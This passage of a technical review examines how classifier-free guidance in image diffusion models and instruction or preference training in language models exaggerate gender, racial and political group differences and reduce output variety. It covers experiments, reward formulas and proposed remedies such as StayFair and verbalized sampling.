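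Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about the unprompted model. Pfrommer and colleagues treat it as a single blurred average, because unprompted pictures tend to be poor. They tested their predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX-Klein-9B and models of their own. For some prompts, the unguided FLUX pictures split almost evenly between two kinds, such as subjects facing left or right. As the guidance scale rose, the kind that matched the prototype became more common, whereas sharpening would have left an even split unchanged. Some pictures of the other kind remained even at high scales.

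*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) explains how a less common kind of picture disappears. Early on, when noise hides the details, guidance pulls every picture towards an exaggerated version of the average for the prompt. That average is closer to the more common kind. When the kinds later separate, few pictures are still near the rarer one. In the last stage, guidance makes pictures of the same kind more alike.

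This looks like sharpening, but the analysis can't distinguish it from representativeness weighting. Jin and colleagues place both kinds of picture equally far from the unprompted average, so both are equally common in the reference group. The two formulas make the same prediction in that special case.

The mismatch with the intended distribution also occurs in models that fill in missing pieces instead of removing noise from whole pictures. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) finds it in these models at every strength of guidance. The worked examples therefore indicate the likely direction of a change, but not its size. Only experiments can show how far guidance moves a group's share in a real generator.

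### Raising the scale in a fixed model

Kim and colleagues kept a model fixed and changed only the guidance scale. They divide the model's total bias into two parts. Model bias is the difference between its output at a reference scale and a chosen target, and guidance bias is the change caused by moving the scale away from that reference.

Their most controlled test uses handwritten digits to represent jobs and the colors red and green to represent two genders. In the training data, the share of red rises evenly across the digits, from 20% to 80%. With guidance off, the output was within 2 percentage points of the training data, which supports the view that fitting adds little exaggeration. The difference grew with the guidance scale, and about two thirds of the increase came between the two lowest scales. Slightly lowering a high scale may therefore remove very little of the exaggeration.

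They also guided one diffusion model with two classifiers, one trained on the original digits and the other on a copy with the red and green shares reversed. The two classifiers pushed the colours in opposite directions, so the direction of the change came from the guidance rather than from whichever colour was already more common in the model's output.

The researchers compared the share of women at a low and a high guidance scale in two real generators, Stable Diffusion 3 (1.5 and 7.5) and FLUX.2 (1 and 5). At each scale, they generated 300 pictures for each of the 100 combinations of 25 occupations and four prompt wordings. The table groups the occupations by their majority gender in the American workforce.

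| | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly male jobs: combinations where men gained | 75.0% | 96.2% |
| Average gain for men in those combinations | 8.4 points | 18.2 points |
| Mostly female jobs: combinations where women gained | 70.8% | 39.6% |
| Average gain for women in those combinations | 5.2 points | 13.1 points |

In FLUX.2, stronger guidance usually failed to add women even in jobs where most workers are women. Some of the majorities are tiny, such as the 50.6% of American scientists who are men and the 50.7% of photographers who are women. The table shows only the effect of changing the guidance scale, not how far either model departs from its training data, which are private.

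### Why male majorities grow more

To explain the difference between men and women, Kim and colleagues plotted each combination's share of women at the high guidance scale against its share at the low scale and fitted a curve. The curve crosses the line of no change at 61% women for Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% for FLUX.2. As guidance rises, the share of women tends to increase in jobs above the crossing and decrease in jobs below it.

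In the simple formula, the crossing equals the share of women in unprompted pictures. Kim and colleagues conclude that both models generate mostly women without a prompt. Even a job with equal numbers of men and women therefore has a larger share of men than the unprompted pictures, so guidance raises the share of men in pictures of that job.

They tested the explanation by shifting the numerical representation of the null prompt, which serves as the reference, in the direction from "female" to "male". The crossings moved to 52% and 50%. The difference in amplification between the two sides of the crossing shrank from 3.8 points to 0.3 in Stable Diffusion 3, and from 8.2 to 4.7 in FLUX.2. Since the job prompts stayed the same, this is good evidence that the unprompted pictures cause much of the asymmetry.

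The crossing is only a rough estimate of the unprompted share. In the digit test, the curve crossed at 45% red although exactly half the training examples were red. For Stable Diffusion 3, even the low scale included some guidance. Kim and colleagues don't know why the unprompted pictures show more women than men. They suggest that developers may have rebalanced gender during training. If so, an attempt to add women overall has led guidance to show fewer of them in particular jobs. The crossing for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is below 50%, possibly because its training pictures show more men than women.

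Guidance doesn't fully explain the excess of men in workforce audits. The simple formula would reproduce the averages in Contreras's audit of 13 generators only if about 95% of the people in pictures generated without a prompt were women. Captions, training data and companies' own corrections probably account for much of the rest.

Seshadri and colleagues' caption study of Stable Diffusion is harder to reconcile with a large effect of guidance. Amplification almost vanished when they used training captions as prompts, although people normally run Stable Diffusion with guidance. One possible reason is that a detailed caption often already determines the person's gender. Guidance might raise the chance of a woman from 95% to 100% for one caption and lower it from 5% to 0% for another, and these changes would cancel out in the job's total. A short prompt such as "a photo of an engineer" leaves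 more room for guidance to change the share of women.

### Representativeness weighting or sharpening

The experiments favour representativeness weighting over sharpening as a description of how guidance changes group shares. Sharpening has no reference group, so it would put the crossing at 50% in every model, and changing the null prompt would not move it. Sharpening also could not push the same model in opposite directions, as the two digit classifiers did.

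Race provides a further test because it has more than two categories. Under sharpening, the largest group's share always rises and the smallest's always falls. Kim and colleagues sorted Stable Diffusion 3's pictures into four racial groups. As guidance increased, the majority's share rose and a minority's fell in pictures of authors, while the reverse happened for singers and scientists. For photographers, two groups' shares rose at once. A group's size therefore did not determine whether its share rose or fell. Software assigned the race labels without a confidence threshold, so the individual curves are less reliable than those for gender.

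But the match with human stereotyping is incomplete. In the human experiments, people compared one group with another, such as girls with boys. A guided generator compares nurses with whatever it draws for an empty prompt, which could include people, landscapes and dogs. Guidance can also produce the same result as sharpening when the reference is balanced, as it roughly was after Kim and colleagues shifted the null prompt.

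A rare but distinctive trait, such as the traditional dress in the earlier example, would be a clearer test, because guidance should make it more common and sharpening should make it rarer. Kim and colleagues measured only gender and race, so their results don't show whether guidance causes the excess of batik and saris in generated pictures.

One experiment produced a result that fits neither formula. Roos and colleagues, whose coloured digits appeared in the previous section, applied very strong guidance (12 on their scale, 13 on the one used here) to a generator that had learned ten digits, each with its own background colour. As expected, the colours of digits 0 to 5 became even more dominant. But the colours of 6, 7 and 8 became too rare, and grey, the colour of 9, disappeared from pictures of 9.

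Grey was the background colour for 90% of the nines in the training data and only about 1% of the other digits. It was both common among nines and distinctive of them, so sharpening and representativeness weighting would each have made it nearly universal among them. Roos and colleagues attribute its disappearance to its position in the colour range. Each colour is a mixture of red, green and blue, and grey lies in the middle, close to the average of all the pictures. Guidance moves pictures away from that average, and so away from grey and towards pure colours such as red or yellow.

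Roos and colleagues may have strengthened the effect by averaging the directions for the ten digits to get the unprompted direction, instead of using one that the network had learned for an empty prompt. Still, the result shows that a sampler can depart from the intended distribution in kind as well as degree. A trait that lies between extremes, such as a medium skin tone, might be affected in the same way, though the experiment involved only digits. The team's main tests of guidance instead used two digits with red and green backgrounds, where neither colour is in the middle, and the imbalance rose steadily with the guidance scale.

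### The number of steps and fresh noise

Changing the number of steps can also alter group shares. Roos and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 with "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of steps from 6 to 250. The share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, which means the share of women fell by about three quarters. An automatic score for picture quality levelled off early, but the share of men kept rising as steps were added.

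The sample at 250 steps had only 673 pictures, of which about nine (1.3%) showed women. Chance could shift that percentage noticeably, but it is unlikely to explain the fall from 5.1%. The experiment doesn't show bias amplification in the strict sense, because Roos and colleagues didn't estimate the share of male lawyers in the training data.

Roos and colleagues suggest that a sampler with few steps makes numerical errors early on, which divert some images from their usual paths towards rarer results. Later steps then correct the visible flaws. If so, the low share of men at six steps is partly due to these errors, and the share at 250 steps is closer to what the model has learned, with the effect of guidance included.

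Some samplers add a little fresh noise before each step and then remove it. In the digit models, more fresh noise made the dominant colours more dominant, and the number of steps mattered only when the sampler added such noise. This casts doubt on the idea that the extra imbalance at many steps comes from fitting alone. In theory, samplers with and without fresh noise give the same distribution when guidance is off, so a difference between them points to errors in the network or in the steps. In Stable Diffusion, however, the number of steps changed the share of men even without fresh noise.

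The timing of the noise also mattered. On a scale where pure noise is 80 and a finished picture is 0, noise added above 40 or below 5 made almost no difference. The picture has no colour at the start, and its colour is fixed by the end. Roos and colleagues could usually guess the final background of the first six digits from about level 15. They propose that noise in the middle of the process makes a picture jump between possible paths, and that most jumps land on a path to the common colour because there are more such paths. They did not repeat the timing test with pictures of people.

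### Limiting guidance or changing the reference

The simplest remedy is to lower the guidance scale, but this makes pictures worse and less faithful to the prompt. Kim and colleagues left the lowest scales out of some tests for this reason, even though most of the change in group shares probably happens at those scales.

Generators can also vary the guidance scale during generation. Jin and colleagues found that strong guidance at the start reduces the range of pictures and that strong guidance at the end makes their details too similar. A schedule that varied the scale improved both quality and variety. Jiang and Ma's schedule weakens guidance when the picture is almost pure noise, and it kept more variety at high guidance strengths on three versions of Stable Diffusion. Neither team counted men and women, and more variety in backgrounds and poses does not guarantee a better balance of groups,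 especially if guidance remains strong while the model determines the person's gender.

Developers can also replace the unprompted model with a different reference. Autoguidance compares the full model with a weaker one given the same prompt. If both models draw women 25% of the time for a job, the ratio for gender is 1 and the simple formula leaves the share unchanged. Kim and colleagues tested a related method, perturbed-attention guidance, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Across its guidance scales, the share of women varied by only 6.4 percentage points on average. But the pictures matched their prompts less well and scored lower on quality than those made with ordinary guidance.

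Kim and colleagues propose a remedy, StayFair, which keeps ordinary guidance but adjusts the null prompt separately for each job. It searches for a shift towards "male" or "female" that makes the share of women about the same at low and high guidance scales. In FLUX.2, this reduced the average variation across scales from 15.9 points to 8.4, with almost no change in automatic scores for quality and fit to the prompt. For race in Stable Diffusion 3, the variation fell only from 20.2 points to 16.0.

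StayFair removes part of the change caused by guidance, but it doesn't correct the imbalance a model has without guidance, so a group's share can stay steady across guidance scales and still be far from even. At the worst guidance scale for each job, the share of women in FLUX.2's pictures was on average 36 percentage points away from an even split with StayFair, compared with 44 without it.

The search also requires many trial pictures for every prompt. A faster version estimates the shift from ten pictures and a table of earlier results. On prompts outside the table, the faster version lowered the average variation in Stable Diffusion 3 from 9.9 points to 8.6. The full search lowered it to 7.8. A wrong estimate can push the output towards one gender and make the bias worse.

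For classifier guidance, StayFair trains the classifier to give similar scores to men and women. Kim and colleagues tested this on pictures of celebrities. For people with blond hair, the variation in the share of women across classifier scales fell from 39.2 points to 12.4. However, part of the original variation may have been accurate, because the share of women should rise once the classifier starts to select for blond hair. The model received no labels, so at a classifier scale of 0 it generated celebrities in general, whereas blond celebrities in the training data are mostly women.

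Even after a model has been corrected, its group shares can still change with the guidance scale. Kim and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had retrained to balance gender at a guidance scale of 7.5. The share of women in its images varied by 19.3 points as the scale changed. Retraining it at randomly chosen scales reduced the variation to 12.0 points but made the average imbalance worse. StayFair reduced the variation to 9.4 points and left the average imbalance about the same.

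A program can also assign a gender to each picture in advance and steer the generator towards it. Kim and colleagues tested two such methods. Fair Diffusion failed at high scales because the job prompt outweighed the instruction about gender, and Weak Guidance failed at low scales because the instruction had too little effect.

*Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) instead adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt as the image forms, to keep it gender-neutral. Without the adjustment, Stable Diffusion 1.4 showed nearly all nurses as women and about 98% of farmers as men. In a preliminary test, the method brought these shares closer to even, but stronger adjustments made the images worse.

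### Guidance built into the weights

Some generators have no separate guidance step because their developers trained its effects into the model through distillation. In distillation, a new model learns to reproduce the output of an existing one, usually in fewer steps. If the existing model used guidance, the new one learns the guided distribution as if it were ordinary data.

In the earlier example, a model that draws 25% women for a job without guidance draws about 7% at a guidance scale of 2. A copy distilled from the guided model would draw about 7% without guidance. If a user then applied guidance to the copy at a scale of 2, and 60% of its unprompted pictures still showed women, the share would fall to about 0.4% under the simple formula.

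Distillation also makes the source of an exaggeration harder to find. Turning off guidance in an ordinary model comes close to showing what it learned from its data, as the digit test did. In a distilled model, the same test shows what it learned from another model's guided pictures. A researcher who compared the distilled model's pictures with the original training data could mistake the effect of guidance for an error in fitting. Separating the two requires the original model, or at least the guidance scale used in distillation.

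## What instruction and preference training change

Language models have no guidance scale, but post-training changes their output in a comparable way. In post-training, developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it to behave as an assistant. This affects both which answers the model gives and how much they vary. Researchers can measure the difference when a developer has released the model from before and after post-training.

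### From base model to assistant

A base model given a question may answer it or add more questions, since the web contains quizzes as well as replies. Developers usually begin with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to predict good answers to sample requests. In preference training, which comes next, people or other models choose the better of two answers to the same request, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind of answer they choose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model first learns from these choices how to score answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a reward model. Some developers add a stage that rewards correct answers to problems a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

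Instruction tuning uses the same penalty as ordinary text prediction, so in theory it keeps the ratios in its examples. But if each request comes with only one answer, a model that fits the examples perfectly gives that answer every time, as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* With varied examples, the result can be different. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on examples can move a model's variety towards its target from above or below, depending on the model and the data.

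### Temperature and truncated sampling

Companies and users can also narrow a model's output without training it. A temperature of T raises each next-word probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so a temperature of 0.5 sharpens the probabilities with a power of 2. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely word. Truncated sampling removes unlikely words. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely words, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least p. If four words have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, a top-p of 0.9 removes the last one and raises the others to 63%, 26% and 11%.

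Instruction and preference training, like other forms of sharpening, tend to make a rare trait rarer, however distinctive it is. But sharpening whole texts can have the opposite effect from sharpening each word. Suppose that 40% of a model's biographies of engineers are about women and share one wording, while the 60% about men divide evenly among three wordings. A temperature of 0.5 lowers the share of women to 31%, because "she" is less likely than "he" at the first word. Squaring the probabilities of whole biographies instead raises it to 57%, because the one biography of a woman is likelier than any one biography of a man. Preference training works on whole answers, so it can turn a minority into a majority in this way.

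### How reward training concentrates answers

Developers penalise a model for moving away from the base model during preference training, because a model that pursued reward alone could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Under the usual penalty, the best possible trained model follows this formula, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

trained probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

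The number β sets the strength of the penalty. For any two answers to the same request, the rescaling cancels out:

trained odds = base odds × exp(difference in reward / β)

Suppose a base model gives two answers equally often, and 55% of raters prefer the first. The standard method of turning choices into rewards sets the difference between the two answers' rewards to the log of the raters' odds, ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If β, the weight on staying close to the base model, is 1, the trained model gives the first answer 55% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.1 the share is 88%, and with β at 0.05 it is 98%.

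*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to argue that a collapsed model has met its training objective, so a better training algorithm wouldn't prevent the collapse. (KL is the standard measure of how far the model has moved from the base model, and mode collapse is the concentration of output on a few answers.) The paper notes that effectively one answer remains when β is 0.001. It also shows that training doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of two answers with the same reward, so a good answer that is rare in the base model stays rare however weak the penalty is.

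That last result is partly reassuring for portrayals of groups. If a base model's portraits of female and male engineers receive the same range of rewards, the share of women doesn't change, even though the portraits within each gender become more alike.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that every answer the base model could give keeps a probability above zero, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. This seems to contradict the earlier result, but both results are correct, because a probability above zero can still be tiny. With β at 0.01, the second answer in the example would appear about once in 500 million attempts. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and the penalty only resists that pressure.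 The collapse therefore happens because the penalty is too weak to offset the differences in reward. The formula describes the end point of training, and a real run may stop well before it.

### Whether raters prefer typical text

Raters may add to the concentration by preferring familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, model the reward as an answer's quality plus a bonus for being typical, equal to τ times the logarithm of its probability in the base model. Substituting this into the formula gives

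trained probability ∝ base probability^(1 + τ/β) × exp(quality / β)

Among equally good answers, a preference for typical text sharpens the distribution by raising probabilities to the power 1 + τ/β. If τ equals β, training squares the probabilities. The formula contains no reference group, so this preference can't by itself favour what is distinctive of a group.

*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bonus with a public collection of answers that people rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compares 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer that was more probable under a base model, with an estimated τ of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model.

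This supports the claim that raters' choices favour probable text, but not necessarily because it is familiar. The clearer of two equally correct answers may be both more probable and more helpful. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula, because they use log-probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

Models may also skew their answers toward ideals. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, asked GPT-4 for the average amount of various things, the ideal amount and the first number that came to mind. For 24 of 36 quantities, the first number differed from the average in the same direction as the ideal. Much of this could come from a tendency to name small numbers, since GPT-4's ideals were usually below its averages. Its first numbers for calories in a day averaged 3.7, although it gave the average as 2,400.

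A second experiment avoids this problem by using a made-up hobby called "glubbing" and telling GPT-4 either that more hours were healthier or that fewer were. The number of hours GPT-4 named still shifted towards the healthier side. The study has no base model for comparison, so it doesn't show whether post-training causes the shift.

### The same questions before and after tuning

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that post-training widens differences between groups. The study put 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey to three base models and their post-trained versions. The models answered as Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, people with upper incomes or Protestants. Each model wrote 100 free-text answers per question for each group, and another model matched them to the survey's four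 options.

The distance between two groups is the share of answers that would have to change for them to match. The table shows the average ratio of the model's distance to the human distance, where 1 is correct.

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.69 | 2.24 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.66 | 2.01 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.70 | 2.06 |

The base models shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size, and the post-trained models doubled them. The post-trained models were also worse at showing which pairs of groups are far apart. Their distances between groups correlated with the human ones at 0.35 to 0.59, compared with 0.61 to 0.75 for the base models.

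Post-training may not explain the whole contrast, because the two kinds of model received different prompts. The base models continued an interview in which the participant had already said, for example, "I am a Democrat". The post-trained models were instructed to write what a person with that attribute would answer. Lutz and colleagues found that an interview format reduces stereotyping even in post-trained models.

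Chance has the opposite effect on the comparison. With 100 answers per group, two groups with identical and evenly spread opinions would still appear about 0.1 apart. This inflates the measured distances more for base models, whose answers are varied, than for post-trained models, whose answers are repetitive. The base models therefore probably shrink real differences more than the table suggests. Also, four of the six groups are political, and models exaggerate political differences most reliably.

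In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) used the same wording for both kinds of model, apart from the chat format. They tested 23 open models, including 11 matched pairs, on people's judgments of how offensive, intimate or polite a text was. They read the probabilities that a model gave to five ratings, with and without a profile of the person judging, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

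Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than annotators did overall. Telling a tuned model that the annotator was Black raised its rating by 0.080, while the same profile raised a base model's rating by only 0.005. Base models still responded to race, because a White profile lowered their ratings by 0.070. Subtracting the White profile's effect from the Black profile's gives a gap of 0.075, close to the real gap of 0.070 between Black and White annotators. The next table applies the same subtraction to the other published averages.

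| Gap in average rating | People | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus White | 0.070 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.003 | 0.018 | 0.043 |
| Intimacy, Black minus White | 0.043 | 0.019 | 0.047 |
| Intimacy, women minus men | 0.029 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Politeness, Black minus White | 0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Politeness, women minus men | −0.004 | 0.002 | −0.011 |

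In every row, the gap is larger for the tuned models than for the base models, whichever group has the higher average. The gap between Asian and White profiles also grew in two of the three tasks. These gaps are between averages, so reduced variety around an unchanged average can't explain them.

Tuning can widen a gap between groups without exaggerating it. On intimacy, it brought the gap between Black and White profiles close to the real figure. On offensiveness, it made a roughly accurate gap too large and enlarged a difference between women and men that barely exists among people. On politeness, the base models already put Black and White annotators in the wrong order, and tuning moved them further apart.

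### Differences already missing from the base model

Other distortions seem to begin before post-training. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) gave models profiles with up to three traits and compared the answers with 15 Pew surveys. Among real people, adding the typical differences for each trait roughly predicts the opinions of a group such as Black Republicans. The models mostly behaved as if they had received only one trait. In 75% to 82% of cases, depending on the model, the error for a two-trait profile was closer to the error for one of its traits than to the sum of the errors for both.

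The models tended to give race and religion too little weight, both before and after instruction tuning. In profiles that paired race with another trait, race prevailed 10.8 percentage points less often in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B than real opinions would justify. Instruction tuning changed this gap by only 0.6 points, and adding the chat format made no further difference. The gap for religion was 5.3 points and also barely changed. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern.

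The test could have missed a change of up to about 6 points for race, so it doesn't rule out a modest effect of tuning. It also measures which trait prevails, not how far apart the groups are. Still, the result may help explain why Wang and colleagues found that simulated attitudes only weakly reflected race and religion. In their audit, the median model kept only a fifth of the real group differences.

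Grief-Albert and colleagues, who report the doubling, used complete written answers instead of probabilities. As with Pew's digital twins, this difference in method may explain more of the conflict with their result. According to *Population Fidelity* (2026), whether a model appears to shrink or enlarge group differences depends partly on how researchers collect its answers.

### Which stage removes the variety

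Two studies followed a model through its training stages. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) used six questions from the World Values Survey and respondents from 12 countries. Each prompt described a real respondent in about 60 words, including age, country, religion and general values. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers within each country by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means the model's answers varied as much as the real ones.

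Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested sampling more directly. They gave a model a distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B, and asked it 200 times for a single draw. They measured error as the share of draws that would have to change to match the distribution, averaged over five distributions.

| Stage | Variety within countries (Llama 3.1 70B to Tulu 3) | Sampling error (OLMo 2) |
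|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.22 | 0.24 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| After DPO | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| After training on checkable answers | 0.60 | 0.44 |

In Ziaei's test, instruction tuning accounts for the whole loss of variety, and preference training restores a little of it. In OLMo 2, the sampling error grows at every stage, and DPO adds about as much as instruction tuning. The tests differ in model and task, so they don't show how much each stage usually contributes, but both find a large effect before any preference training. Jang and colleagues also saw the mean error rise from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral 7B, whose developers describe instruction tuning but no reinforcement learning from human feedback. The preference for typical text can't explain effects that appear without preference training.

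Ziaei's first step also changed the prompt, since the base model received plain text and the later versions received a chat. Jang and colleagues avoided this by keeping the prompt fixed and adding different amounts of the change that tuning makes to a model's weights. OLMo 2's error rose from 0.24 with none of the instruction-tuning change to 0.32 with all of it and 0.41 with 125% of it. Extra training by itself was not the cause, since a version of Qwen 2.5 with extra training on text without instructions had an error of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the base model and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned one.

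A score of 1 is also not quite the right target for Ziaei's main test, which always took the model's most likely answer. Ziaei estimates that the best possible single guess for each profile would keep only about 31% of the real spread. Some loss of spread could therefore come with better prediction, but instruction tuning raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The loss of variety was uneven across countries. Relative to real answers, the base model's answers were as varied in the five Western countries (Australia, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States) as in the other seven. After instruction tuning, the model kept 81% of the real variety in the Western countries and 43% elsewhere. When Ziaei then trained the DPO version on survey answers, the figure for Nigeria fell to 11%, so a reader of the simulated answers would conclude that Nigerians nearly all agree.

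Base models aren't a simple solution. The base model in Ziaei's test varied too much. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), base models gave far more invalid answers than instruction-tuned models, whose answers varied less than people's.

### From less variety to wider gaps

Less variation within each group's answers doesn't by itself change the gap between two groups' averages. The gap widens only if each group's answers collapse to one that differs from the group's original average. The invented example below has two candidates.

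| Answer on a four-point scale | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 45% | 25% | 10% | 2.25 |
| Group B | 10% | 45% | 25% | 20% | 2.55 |

If each group's answers collapse onto its most common answer, both groups end at 2 and the gap of 0.3 disappears. If they collapse onto its most distinctive answer, A ends at 1 and B at 4, a gap of 3 points, because each of those answers is twice as common in one group as in the other. Collapse onto the most common answers can also widen a gap when those answers differ, as in the earlier example of liberals and conservatives.

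Preference training could in theory produce the second kind. Suppose raters reward a character for sounding unmistakably like the requested group, with a reward of c log(p/q), where p is an answer's probability for that group and q is its probability for the reference group. The reward formula then multiplies p by (p/q)^(c/β), which is representativeness weighting with θ = c/β. But the evidence from raters in *Verbalized Sampling* is about typical answers, not distinctive ones.

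The data on lost variety mostly suggest that models collapse onto the most common answer. When Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a target of 70% A and 30% B, it answered A every time, and it answered B when they swapped the percentages. This test involves no groups, so it could not have shown a pull towards distinctive answers.

Answers to Ziaei's survey question about whether a man may be justified in beating his wife differed by country. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10, the average was 3.44 in Kenya and 2.23 in Nigeria, and the most common answer overall was 1. The model trained on survey answers gave 1 for all 1,544 respondents, and GPT-4o's answers also didn't vary. The difference between countries therefore disappeared, whereas collapse onto each country's distinctive answers would have raised the Kenyan answers. Because the most common answer is also the socially desirable one, this example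 can't show which of the two the answers collapsed toward.

Collapse onto common answers could also produce the doubled distances in the Pew survey if the groups' most common answers usually differ. Grief-Albert and colleagues report only an average over all questions, so their figures can't confirm this. A decisive test would use questions where two groups share their most common answer but differ in their most distinctive one.

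Women and men gave nearly the same average ratings of offensiveness, yet a female profile raised the tuned models' ratings, while a male one hardly changed them. Neither kind of collapse fully explains this. Occhipinti and colleagues attribute it to a stereotyped expectation about who takes offence. A change in how a model represents a group can therefore widen a gap, as can a loss of variety.

Post-training can also make it harder for a model to express a group's view. Dierking and colleagues trained three models on everyday decisions where two cultural values conflict, such as individual choice and loyalty to a group, and always rewarded the same side. The models then chose that side by default, even on new topics. With more training, they also chose it when the prompt told them to follow the opposite value. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer expressed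 the value in the prompt. A model trained this way to favor individual choice would give individualist answers for a collectivist group, which reduces the difference between groups.

### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

A post-trained model may have learned how varied a group is and still not reflect that variety in its outputs. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of attempts. Raising the temperature within the permitted range can't correct a collapse this strong. In some of the tests by Jang and colleagues, the likeliest answer was more than a million times as probable as the next. Turning that into a 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the maximum is 2.

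When the researchers asked GPT-4o to state the distribution as percentages, its average error fell from 0.52 to 0.03, but the prompt already contained the distribution and the model only had to repeat it. In a more informative test on 100 opinion questions, a single request for the distribution of American opinion had an error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 for answers collected from 100 personas. The single request still had the lower error when the personas were matched to the actual respondents.

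Post-trained models are often better than base models at this kind of description. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, two of the three post-trained models described the answers of the population and the six groups more accurately than their base versions did. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average error of 0.14, about half the error from assuming every option is equally popular.

A model can describe the variety within each group well and still get the gaps between groups wrong. Rennard and Xypolopoulos mainly asked models to divide 1,000 imaginary respondents among the possible answers. The answers within each group were more varied than real ones, which conflicts with the studies of collapse but makes sense when a model is describing a whole group. Yet GPT-4o-mini still exaggerated some differences between groups. On average, 3.9% of men's or women's real answers would have to change to match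 the whole population's, compared with 7.4% of the model's answers. For political parties, the figures were 7.1% and 13.0%, while for race both were 8.0%. Some of the excess may be noise, because repeated runs of the same prompt differed by about 12%.

### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to ask for several answers at once. Zhang and colleagues recommend asking for about five responses with their probabilities. In creative writing, this increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one response at a time, and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. The probabilities may not be necessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that the method works about as well as asking for a list of answers, or slightly worse. Because the model can balance its list with either method, van der Linden and colleagues sent their requests separately.

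For researchers who need one answer per simulated person, Jang and colleagues suggest varying the order of the options and the wording of the question between requests. This cut the error on opinion questions by 21%. But some of the added variety comes from the model's sensitivity to order and wording rather than from differences among people, so more accurate totals don't mean that the gaps between groups are right.

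Training on what a group's members write or answer gives the model better evidence about them, but the training objective can undo the benefit. Ziaei used DPO to train a Tulu 3 model on survey answers. Accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, but variety fell from 0.64 to 0.50. A reward meant to match the distribution of answers did worse. It scored a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by how common its answer was among real respondents in the same country. Variety was 0.21 with this reward, compared with 0.70 with a plain accuracy reward. Like accuracy in a labelling program, this reward is highest when the model always gives the most common answer.

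Ziaei recovered some variety by sending 5% of the requests to a smaller model without survey training. This raised the overall figure from 0.51 to 0.62 on separate test data but lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Nigeria's figure rose only from 0.13 to 0.36.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested a model whose developers had trained a separate version for each group on Reddit forums where members of that group answer questions. Across 193 survey questions and ten groups, these versions matched the distribution of people's answers better than persona prompts did. Persona prompts were slightly better at reproducing which opinions go together, but neither method came close to the human pattern. A simulated group can therefore match the real share of people who hold each opinion and still combine those opinions unrealistically.

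Developers can also change post-training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes Spectrum Tuning, which trains on many valid answers to the same request, and DivPO, which keeps good but rare answers in the preference data. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that are rare in the base model until all good answers become equally likely. This helps find many solutions to a problem, but it would misrepresent groups. If portraits of women and men were equally good for every job, the model would show women as half of all mechanics and half of all nurses, removing a real difference.

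Dierking and colleagues instead let the developer set how often each viewpoint should appear, then train the model to maximise reward within that limit. In their experiments, this moved the model's default answers on one value closer to the chosen shares while training improved its reward on another value. The method could in principle keep a group's traits at their base rates, but the developer would first have to choose a baseline for every group and trait, and training would reproduce any error in those baselines.

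### Preference training of image generators

Developers also train image generators on people's choices between pictures. The same reward formula applies, with a finished picture in place of an answer, and the training's effect on group differences depends on what the raters like.

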